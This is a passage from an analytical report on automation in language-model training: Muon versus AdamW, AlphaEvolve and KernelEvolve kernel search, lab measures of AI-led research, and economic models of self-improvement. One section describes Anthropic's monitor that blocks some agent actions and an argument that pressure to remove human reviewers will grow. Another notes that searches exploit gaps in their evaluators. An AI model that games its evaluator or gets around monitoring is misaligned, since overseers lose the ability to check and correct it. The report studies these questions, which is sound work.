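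The settings in the table suggest that developers often copy one another. Adam's default for β₂, which sets how far back the average of squared gradients reaches, is 0.999, or roughly 1,000 steps. Eight of the ten entries that give a value use 0.95, or about 20 steps. OpenAI used 0.95 for GPT-3, and NVIDIA still used it six years later. BLOOM, an open model almost exactly the size of GPT-3, was also trained with GPT-3's highest and final learning rates. Copying a setting that worked takes no computation, so an automated search has to find settings good enough to justify the computation it uses.

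Adam's popularity does not come from theoretical guarantees. Dereich and colleagues prove that it can settle on a wrong answer even in a very simple problem. Suppose the data are 0 nine times in ten and 1 the rest of the time, and the optimizer looks for the number with the smallest average squared distance to them, which is 0.1. Plain gradient descent finds 0.1 if its learning rate shrinks suitably, but Adam does not. It would find the right answer only if the two values were equally common. The error shrinks as batches grow, so it may matter little in frontier runs.

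*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describe models trained mainly with Muon. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a switch from AdamW to a Muon variant partway through training.

| Model | Optimizer | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2023) | Not disclosed | Transformer |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | AdamW | Transformer |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | AdamW | Transformer |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Muon with clipping | Mixture of experts, close to DeepSeek-V3's design |
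| GLM-5 (2026) | Muon, applied to each attention head separately | Mixture of experts |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | AdamW | Mixture of experts that combines Mamba and Transformer layers |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Muon for most weights, AdamW for the rest | Mixture of experts with the team's own attention and layer connections |
| Motif 3 (2026) | Muon with clipping | Mixture of experts |
| MiMo-V2.6 (2026) | AdamW, then a Muon variant | Mixture of experts |

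People designed every optimizer and every type of architecture in the table.

### Muon's path from a contest to 1.6 trillion weights

Keller Jordan spent much of 2024 trying to train small networks as fast as possible. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) cites three of his works from that year: a recipe that trains an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 seconds on one GPU, the nanoGPT speedrun, and the post that introduced Muon. The speedrun's code is public, so others could rerun the Muon experiments. The speedrun resembled an outer loop in which people proposed the changes.

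Muon needed adjustments for larger models. In early 2025 a Moonshot AI team added weight decay and changed the size of the updates, and by July the company had used a version called MuonClip to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens, and credits Muon with faster convergence and more stable training.

An attention head gives each pair of tokens a score for how much one should draw on the other. In long runs with Muon these scores can keep growing, and the clipping in MuonClip limits them. In *Motif 3*, a program checked the scores every ten steps. When a head's largest score passed 100, the program shrank the head's query and key weights, the two matrices whose product gives the scores. For example, shrinking both matrices to about 83 percent of their size brings a largest score of 144 back to 100. The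 limit was raised to 200 for a later stage with longer texts. The program checked only every tenth step because the fast attention kernel never writes out the scores, and recomputing them takes a lot of work.

This is the closest these recipes come to a controller, since the program reads a signal and intervenes during the run. But people wrote the rule and chose both limits, and the program acts only when a score gets too high.

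DeepSeek made two more changes for its next model. An attention layer stores the query weights of all its heads in one matrix, and plain Muon orthogonalizes the whole matrix together. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that orthogonalizing each head's weights separately worked better in tests, and that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 found the same. DeepSeek also stopped using Adam for the embedding tables and the output layer, where Adam's two running averages took up too much memory. The replacement keeps one average, as Muon does, and then applies Sinkhorn balancing, which rescales rows and columns in turn. The paper reports that this also worked better than Adam.

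Muon succeeded quickly in large part because it is easy to try. It takes a few lines of code, stores less than AdamW, and needs no meta-training. When engineers found a fault, they could see which step caused it and change that step. They could apply the same clipping to a learned optimizer, but a fault inside the learned network would be harder to locate and might need another round of meta-training. In the controlled tests, Muon's gains over AdamW were modest and shrank with model size, but they were enough for several companies to switch.

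*MiMo-V2.6* gives a different reason for switching. Xiaomi pretrained its base model with AdamW, then found that AdamW used data less efficiently as the batch size for reinforcement learning increased. It moved the hidden weight matrices to a Muon variant during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Earlier research had warned that such a switch can harm a model. Xiaomi saw no spike in the loss, so the switch was stable, but this does not show that it worked better than staying with AdamW.

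### Fine-tuning can reverse Muon's advantage

Developers choose an optimizer largely by its pretraining loss, but users get a model that has been trained further. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested whether an optimizer's advantage in pretraining loss lasts through fine-tuning. They pretrained models of 30 to 600 million weights on up to 154 billion tokens, with Muon and with AdamW, and then fine-tuned them on four datasets, including mathematics questions and instructions. They made almost 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

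After fine-tuning, they measured the loss on the new task and the loss on ordinary pretraining text, which rises if the model forgets. With a higher fine-tuning learning rate, a model usually learns more of the new task but also forgets more, so they tried many rates and compared the best combinations of the two losses that each pretrained model could reach.

Muon had a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every amount of data. After fine-tuning, Muon stayed ahead only when the models had been pretrained on little data. With more data, the models pretrained with AdamW learned the new task better and forgot less. On the mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per weight for the smallest model and at only 10 for the largest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 21 tokens per weight and Llama 3 405B on about 39, so both would be well past the point where AdamW overtakes Muon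 if the trend continued in larger models.

Li and colleagues trace the reversal to how far a model's correct answer stands out from the wrong ones. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives each token a raw score. Their measure for one prediction is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{correct score} - \text{average wrong score}}{\text{standard deviation of the wrong scores}}$$

If the correct token scores 10 and the wrong ones score 2, 4 and 6, the ratio is 3.7. If the wrong ones score 0, 4 and 8, their average is the same but the ratio falls to 1.8, and a small disturbance such as fine-tuning can more easily push a wrong token to the top. Models trained with Muon had the higher ratio when pretrained on little data, and models trained with AdamW had the higher ratio when pretrained on a lot, which is consistent with the reversal.

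Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, found the opposite. They pretrained models of 124 and 354 million weights on at least 40 tokens per weight, where Li's results suggest AdamW should do better. They then fine-tuned the models with Adam on three instruction datasets, and those pretrained with Muon predicted the new text better every time. They did not compare this gain with how much the models forgot. A model can learn more and also forget more, so this could explain part of the conflict. The datasets and tuning also differed.

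Neither group tested a model above 600 million weights, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more than 2,000 times that size. Developers also run fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for far longer than either experiment did. The reversal is therefore a reason for developers to compare optimizers after all training is done, but it is weak evidence that they chose the wrong one. The reversal also matters for automated search, because a program that scores optimizers by pretraining loss would have picked Muon in all of Li's comparisons.

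### Architecture and data

DeepSeek's engineers kept the Transformer and the mixture of experts for V4 and redesigned the parts that caused problems. Attention over a million tokens is slow because the model must store and search an entry for every earlier token. Some V4 layers merge neighbouring entries and attend to a selection of the merged ones, while others merge more entries together and attend to all of the results. At a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27 percent as much computation per new token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and stores 10 percent as many entries.

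The connections between layers show how such a design comes about. Other researchers had proposed hyper-connections, which replace the Transformer's single running state with several parallel states X and mix them at each layer:

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

F is the layer, and A, B and C are small learned mappings. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. If B enlarges the states by 10 percent at each layer, they grow about 300-fold over 60 layers. DeepSeek therefore requires the entries of B to be zero or more and each row and column to sum to 1. With two states of 4 and 2, a B of 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere gives 3.8 and 2.2. B mixes the states but cannot amplify them. A search program that picks layers from a fixed list could not have made this change, because no such list included the constraint.

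Xiaomi's engineers also relied on experiments, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) includes tests of a hybrid design in which some layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. The main known product of automated search in language models is still Primer's squared ReLU.

It is much harder to tell how a data mixture was chosen. The summary of *DeepSeek-V4* describes the pretraining data as more than 32 trillion "diverse and high-quality tokens". Even a full list of percentages would not show whether engineers or a program like DoReMi chose them. The Allen Institute for AI is more open about OLMo 3 (2025). It trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to search for a good one before the main run, so this counts as offline search.

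### Undisclosed recipes

The companies with the strongest models publish the least about how they train them. Dereich and colleagues found no disclosed optimizer for GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini or Grok, so the published record mostly covers developers who release their weights. A company with a learned optimizer that beat Muon would have good reason not to disclose it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that closed companies don't have a large secret advantage from automated training methods. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning, although the model's recipe consists of hand-designed parts. If closed companies had an automated procedure that saved most of the compute, the gap would probably be wider. A 10 percent saving would not show up in this comparison, since the companies also differ in chips, data and staff.

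Published recipes also leave out the trials behind them. A report can give a limit of 100 for attention scores but omit how many other limits the team tried, or whether a program picked them. The formulas don't settle the question either. Lion's looks as if a person could have written it, though a program search found it, and Muon relies on three numerically tuned constants. Outsiders can therefore tell that developers use short formulas with fixed settings, but often not how much searching produced them.

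### Chollet's forecast

In January 2019, François Chollet forecast that automated search would replace hand-found tricks within ten years. With a little over two years left, the published recipes for large language models are far from fulfilling that forecast. People designed these models' optimizers, attention and connections between layers. Search programs do have a real role in narrower work, such as tuning settings on small models and designing networks for phones.

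Muon went from a post in 2024 to Kimi K2 in less than a year, so the remaining time is enough for one new method to spread. But Chollet's forecast requires most of the tricks to come from search instead of people, and the best candidates from search so far, Lion and the squared ReLU, replaced only one component each. The forecast will probably fail for language models if "search" means programs like those of 2019. A looser version that includes agents that write training code could still come true, though in Prime Intellect's trial the agents improved the record only by combining methods that people had already published.

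## Company reports of models that optimize their own training pipeline

Published recipes name optimizers and layers but rarely describe the code that runs them on the chips. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all reported that language models now write or speed up much of their code. At Google, Gemini models improved a kernel used to train Gemini. This is the fourth level of control, in which a model edits its own training, but engineers set up the search and finalized the result before the next run began.

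### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the system behind the Gemini result. It works much like the search that produced Lion, except that it uses language models to propose changes instead of making them at random.

1. A programmer writes instructions, supplies a working program to start from, and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate program.
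2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database and builds a prompt from them.
3. Gemini models propose changes. The fast Gemini Flash supplies a wide range of ideas, and the more capable Gemini Pro supplies fewer but better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve compiles the new programs, and the evaluator tests and scores them.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the cycle repeats.

A database that kept only the top-scoring programs would soon fill with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which uses AlphaEvolve to speed up computation on encrypted data, describes two ways to prevent this. One is to run several separate populations, called islands. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

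*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that people typically still have to write the evaluator. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems and reports that most took hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on how mathematicians work with the system, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. Both accounts can be right. A first evaluator is quick to write, but a search exploits whatever the evaluator leaves out, as Woehrle and colleagues found when evolution kept choosing networks that had access to the answer.

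### Why kernels suit this kind of search

A chip has a small fast memory and a large slow one. The matrices in a language model are too big for the fast memory, so the kernel cuts them into blocks, multiplies the blocks and adds up the results. To multiply two n × n matrices in blocks of side b, a simple kernel loads about

$$\frac{2n^3}{b}$$

numbers into fast memory. For n = 4,096 and b = 256, that is about 540 million numbers. Blocks of side 512 would halve it, provided the fast memory can hold three of them at once, two to multiply and one to collect the result. Real chips have several levels of memory and many cores, and the matrices are rarely square, so engineers find the best division hard to derive but easy to test.

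The test is exact because how a kernel divides the work does not change the answer, apart from rounding. A program can compare the output with a known result and immediately reject a faulty kernel. Timing a kernel is also quick. By contrast, an agent that edits Karpathy's training script has to judge a design from a noisy five-minute run, which may be a poor guide to a week-long run. Short-horizon bias, which misled learned optimizers and greedy controllers, hardly arises with kernels, because a kernel that saves a millisecond in the test saves it at every step of the real run, as long as the chip and matrix shapes stay the same.

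Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to redesign a small optimization procedure whose score was just as exact. The procedure searches for ways to multiply matrices with as few multiplications of single numbers as possible. Over 15 successive mutations, AlphaEvolve changed the procedure's optimizer, starting weights, loss function and hyperparameter search. The redesigned procedure found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Here a language model improved an update rule, but for a single mathematical problem rather than for training a model on data.

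### One percent of Gemini's training time

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication in Gemini. Google DeepMind reports that this made the kernel 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Amdahl's law connects the two figures. If a part of a program takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the fraction of the total time saved is

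$$p\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

With s = 1.23 and a saving of 0.01, p is 0.01/(1 − 1/1.23), so the kernel took about 5 percent of the training time. (If "23 percent" means that the kernel takes 23 percent less time, p is 4.3 percent.) Eliminating the kernel's running time would have saved only about 5 percent. A second improvement of the same size would save 0.8 percent, because the kernel now takes a smaller share of the total.

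That saving is small next to the 9 percent fewer steps that matrix optimizers needed at 8 billion weights in Wen's tests. But engineers can rely on it, since a faster kernel leaves the model's loss unchanged. In a training run the size of the one for DeepSeek's 2024 model, it would save twice as many GPU-hours as Prime Intellect's agents used. Google DeepMind's announcement gives no figure for the compute its search used, so it is unknown how much training is needed before the saving exceeds that compute, although timing kernels should take far less compute than training networks.

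AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used GPU kernel for attention, by up to 32.5 percent. Engineers rarely edit such low-level code because compilers already optimize it heavily. Google DeepMind does not report the effect on a whole training run, but if attention took a tenth of the run's time, the full speedup would shorten the run by about 2.5 percent.

The largest saving in the announcement may be outside training. AlphaEvolve found a short scheduling rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to Google's machines. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources and had been in use for over a year by May 2025.

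### The May 2026 update

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing Google's TPU chips. In two days, the system found better cache replacement policies (rules for what to drop from fast memory when it is full), which had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20 percent the extra writing that Google's Spanner database does for each request. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so either later gains were small or Google chose not to publish them.

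Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. In *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, Beyer (2026) says customers provide a baseline algorithm and their goals and get readable code back. Some early users reported much larger gains than Google's own. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers and improved the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, made both training and using its models of the forces between atoms about four times faster.

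These companies probably started from code that had more room for improvement than Gemini's. A doubling in speed means that half of the original running time was avoidable, which is unlikely in a program that a large team has tuned for years. The customers' figures also come from Google's own page, which does not describe their original code.

### KernelEvolve at Meta

*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system that writes kernels for Meta's ad-ranking models. Meta runs these models on chips from NVIDIA and AMD and on its own chip, MTIA, and each type of chip needs its own version of every kernel. Meta's team estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write each version, and new chips arrive every 12 to 18 months and make the old versions obsolete.

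The system takes a description of a kernel and searches through a tree of candidate programs, testing each one and using the results to decide where to search next. Language models have been trained on little public code for MTIA, so the system also looks up facts about the chip in a database and adds them to its prompts. It produced correct versions of 160 standard operations on each of three types of chip, or 480 kernels, and solved all 250 problems in the public KernelBench benchmark. Meta's figure of two to eight weeks of expert work per kernel would imply 18 to 74 years for all 480, which is surely too high because many standard operations are simple and already have good kernels.

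Meta reports that KernelEvolve cuts kernel development from weeks to hours and that its kernels run up to 17 times as fast as baselines. The baselines are PyTorch's versions, not the best kernels an expert could write. By Amdahl's law, making an operation 17 times as fast saves only 1.9 percent of the total time if the operation used to take 2 percent of it.

Much of KernelEvolve's value comes from supplying kernels that nobody had time to write. If one step of data preparation has no kernel, Meta may have to run that step on separate servers, which in one example raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds. When the alternative is no kernel, an automated system doesn't need to beat an expert to be useful. This applies less to training a language model, which has only a few main kernels, and experts already work on those extensively.

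### Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up

*When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, describes a test that the company gives every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up.

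The models all started from the same code, so the progress between them is real, but the size of the speed-up depends on how slow that code was. Making a program 52 times as fast means removing 98 percent of its running time, and Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training. The human figure is the time a person needs to reach a 4-fold speed-up, so it does not show how far an engineer would get in two weeks.

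| Training code | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|
| Small model in Anthropic's test (Mythos Preview) | 52 times |
| Schrödinger's force models (AlphaEvolve) | About 4 times |
| Klarna's Transformer (AlphaEvolve) | 2 times |
| Gemini (AlphaEvolve) | 1.01 times |

The systems and tasks differ, so the rows do not rank the agents. Gemini's training code was probably by far the best tuned of the four. The last row is the most relevant to a company training a frontier model.

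### Measures of AI-led research

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on how much of their research language models do. Each figure counts something different.

| Company | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of the lines added to its main code that Claude wrote | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) |
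| Anthropic | Employees' median estimate of their output, relative to having no AI | About 4 times (March 2026) |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Eight-hour days of agent running time per day of human work | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also expects the true gain in March to have been somewhat lower than the 130 surveyed employees estimated, and cites research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

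The 26 percent comes from Anthropic's prototype R&D Automation Index, which it published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its work from Slack messages and other internal records. The share at AL4 was under 1 percent in February. By August, more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

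According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for this measurement and that having AI systems rate AI-generated work is a risk. The index also has a sharp threshold between AL3 and AL4. If slightly broader instructions from supervisors moved a quarter of the work from AL3 to AL4, the index would jump even if the research advanced no faster. Because the index measures the share of work that Claude leads, it would also include a week of useless experiments.

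OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and made the measurements itself. Among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, well short of a few days, more than half required a researcher to intervene at least once.

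OpenAI's figure of 3.1 measures running time, and an agent can run for hours on a wrong idea. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes it as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. OpenAI also found that each researcher was running more experiments, but notes that its computing power had also grown. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

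### Who approves a change

In the AlphaEvolve cases, people write the evaluator and decide whether to use the result. VentureBeat reports that TPU designers checked AlphaEvolve's change to an arithmetic circuit before it went into an upcoming chip. Google DeepMind stresses that the scheduling rule for Borg is readable code that engineers can debug and predict. By Karnofsky's definition, AlphaEvolve is a tool, even though it runs thousands of tests without asking for approval. People can approve its results quickly because the tests have already shown whether a kernel is correct and fast.

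Approval is slower for ordinary code, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more. Amdahl's law applies to organizations too. Suppose writing code takes 40 percent of a project's time and agents make it eight times as fast. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4/8, or 65 percent, of its former time, which makes it only about 1.5 times as fast. Most of the remaining time goes to review, decisions and waiting for experiments. Gwern's first argument is that a system slows down when people must approve every action, which implies that there will be pressure to remove the reviewers.

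Anthropic has already automated part of the checking. Another Claude model reads proposed code changes before they go into the main code, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chat service. The company also monitors its research and engineering agents. About 30,000 of them work at any one time on its busiest internal platform. The monitor checks every action before it happens and, according to Mint, blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion actions in August, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews records afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people.

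At Anthropic, people no longer approve most individual actions, though they still supervise the tasks. At OpenAI, people choose the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a model. At both companies, people still seem to decide whether to use a new method in a large training run.

### Missing comparisons

A before-and-after test on the same chip is enough to show that AlphaEvolve's kernel beat the one Google was using, but not that a language model was the best way to find it. Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't compare AlphaEvolve with an ordinary search program, which might have found an equally fast kernel by trying many ways of dividing the same matrices. In Ferreira's comparison on Karpathy's task, a classical search tied with a frontier model.

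Companies also choose which results to announce. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of its mathematical problems and improved on it in 20 percent. For kernels, chips and data centers, the company listed only improvements, so outsiders cannot tell how many searches found no improvement.

The research figures lack a comparison between similar work done with and without agents. One of Anthropic's own experiments shows how much a control can matter. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it what to do next. A second Claude, which knew how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the model's suggestion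 only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic presents the 64 percent figure as a way to compare models, and the 20 percent figure shows why it is not evidence that Claude has better judgment than the company's researchers.

Anthropic did compare agents with people, in an experiment on whether a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. It measured how much of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers each group could close. Two researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Like AlphaEvolve, the agents did best with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

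Surveys are a poor substitute for such tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the size of the staff survey, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and people's difficulty in judging how much AI helps them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research long before automating all of it.

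A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning similar tasks to engineers with and without agents, or with an old and a new model, and comparing the results that end up in a trained model. Until one does, the figures show that agents do a great deal of work at these companies, but not how much that work improves the models.

### Has development sped up?

If automation gave developers a large advantage, their models should improve faster. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model Anthropic released in September 2026, reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace of development. That month, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, outside commentator Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research and that measured progress had not accelerated. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*,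 Naam also argues that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Newer evidence points the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, reported on an investigation for which Anthropic gave METR extensive access. Noahpinion quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration it saw in late 2025, and as guessing that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace had risen by 50 percent, for example, AI would account for 40 of those 50 percentage points. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has acknowledged its pace could now be twice that of 2024–2025. That is a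 possibility rather than a finding, but it is a marked change from the system card.

METR's report is the strongest evidence so far that automated research gives a developer an advantage, because METR saw internal data instead of relying on the company's summary. However, outsiders cannot check the report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations. METR used Anthropic's internal measure of capability, while Naam relied on public data, which may explain part of their disagreement.

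Even if METR's guess is right, it covers the acceleration from all the help that agents give, including debugging, running experiments and writing ordinary software. Nothing public shows how much of the acceleration came from agents improving kernels, optimizers or other parts of training. The only such gain that a company has quantified for a frontier model is still the 1 percent that Google reported in May 2025.

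## Economic estimates of the pressure to automate training

A rival could easily have done without Google's 1 percent saving. Competition pushes a developer to automate only if it would otherwise fall too far behind to catch up by copying the automated method or spending more on compute. The faster training improves anyway, the less time a given saving is worth.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

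Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. The paper also found that growth in compute improved performance more than better algorithms did.

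Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one capability scale. They related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

$$C = k\,\log F + b$$

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). For frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168 across three families of Llama models, which gives a factor of about 6. This factor depends heavily on k. It is 4 using the Llama 2 family alone and 20 using Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1 to 50.

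Other estimates are just as uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anson Ho, who led both papers, now guesses 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, he also accepts a serious objection to the 2024 paper, which assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could make the growth as much as nine times slower.

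### The share that came from automated methods

None of these estimates separates automated methods from human ideas. The closest is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues split the progress into individual innovations. They trained small networks, changing one component at a time. Common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference, and the choice of optimizer changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

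The large gains came from two changes that help more as compute grows. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM. Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and switching to Chinchilla's balance of weights and data contributed 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. People designed the Transformer and worked out the Chinchilla rule, so automated search supplied at most part of the remaining factor of about 2.6.

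This calculation extends small experiments by about five orders of magnitude in compute. It also leaves out better data, which Ho thinks explains much of the measured progress and to which learned filters such as DataRater could have contributed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, for recent models, the share of advances produced by AI is one of the biggest unknowns, and they ask companies to publish it.

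### What a saving is worth on a $4.1 billion budget

Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to The Information, as cited by Epoch AI. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, VeLO's meta-training would cost about $6 million. By the break-even rule, a 1 percent saving on Anthropic's training budget would repay that several times over.

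A saving of s lets a company train as if it had 1/(1 − s) times the compute. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a rival without the method reaches the same point after

$$t=\frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-s}}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

| Saving | Worth on $4.1 billion | Extra spending a rival needs to match it | Lead if g = 3 | Lead if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $41 million | $41 million | 3 days | 2 days |
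| 10% | $410 million | $456 million | 35 days | 17 days |
| 40% | $1.64 billion | $2.73 billion | 170 days | 81 days |

A method can therefore be very profitable without putting much pressure on rivals. Budgets are also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That includes serving customers, but if 60 percent went to research and training, as in 2025, Anthropic would be spending about $24 billion a year on them. A 1 percent saving would then be worth $240 million a year, though the lead over rivals would still be about three days.

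Matching a rival can also take much less money than the table suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If Anthropic's split is similar, a rival could match a 10 percent saving on the final runs for about $46 million.

A faster pace of research puts more pressure on rivals than a one-time saving does. If automation makes a company's research 50 percent faster, a rival without it falls another six months behind every year. The economic models of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, mostly concern this effect.

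### Cunningham's model of the feedback loop

Cunningham's team of nine economists asks when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. The loop sustains itself if

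$$r \times \varepsilon_R \times \varepsilon_C > 1$$

Each factor measures one link in the loop. If research effort permanently rises by 1 percent, algorithms eventually become r percent more efficient. ε_C is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. ε_R is the proportional rise in research effort for each point gained on that index.

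Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Data on past models give an ε_C of about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, to research effort.

One estimate is that each additional point in a model's score adds about 9 percent to staff output. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9 percent per point (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087). With these numbers, a threefold improvement in algorithms would raise research effort by a factor of 1.86, which would eventually improve algorithms by the same factor. The next round would improve them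 by a factor of 1.42, and each later round would add less.

The conclusion depends on the estimate of yearly progress. If everything else in the calculation stays the same, the threshold moves as follows:

| Algorithmic progress per year | r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6× | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

At Ho's guess of 10, Cunningham's estimate of 9 percent would be enough. But that estimate relies on the staff survey, whose results Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high. A twofold gain in output would give only about 4 percent per point, which is too little in every row. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

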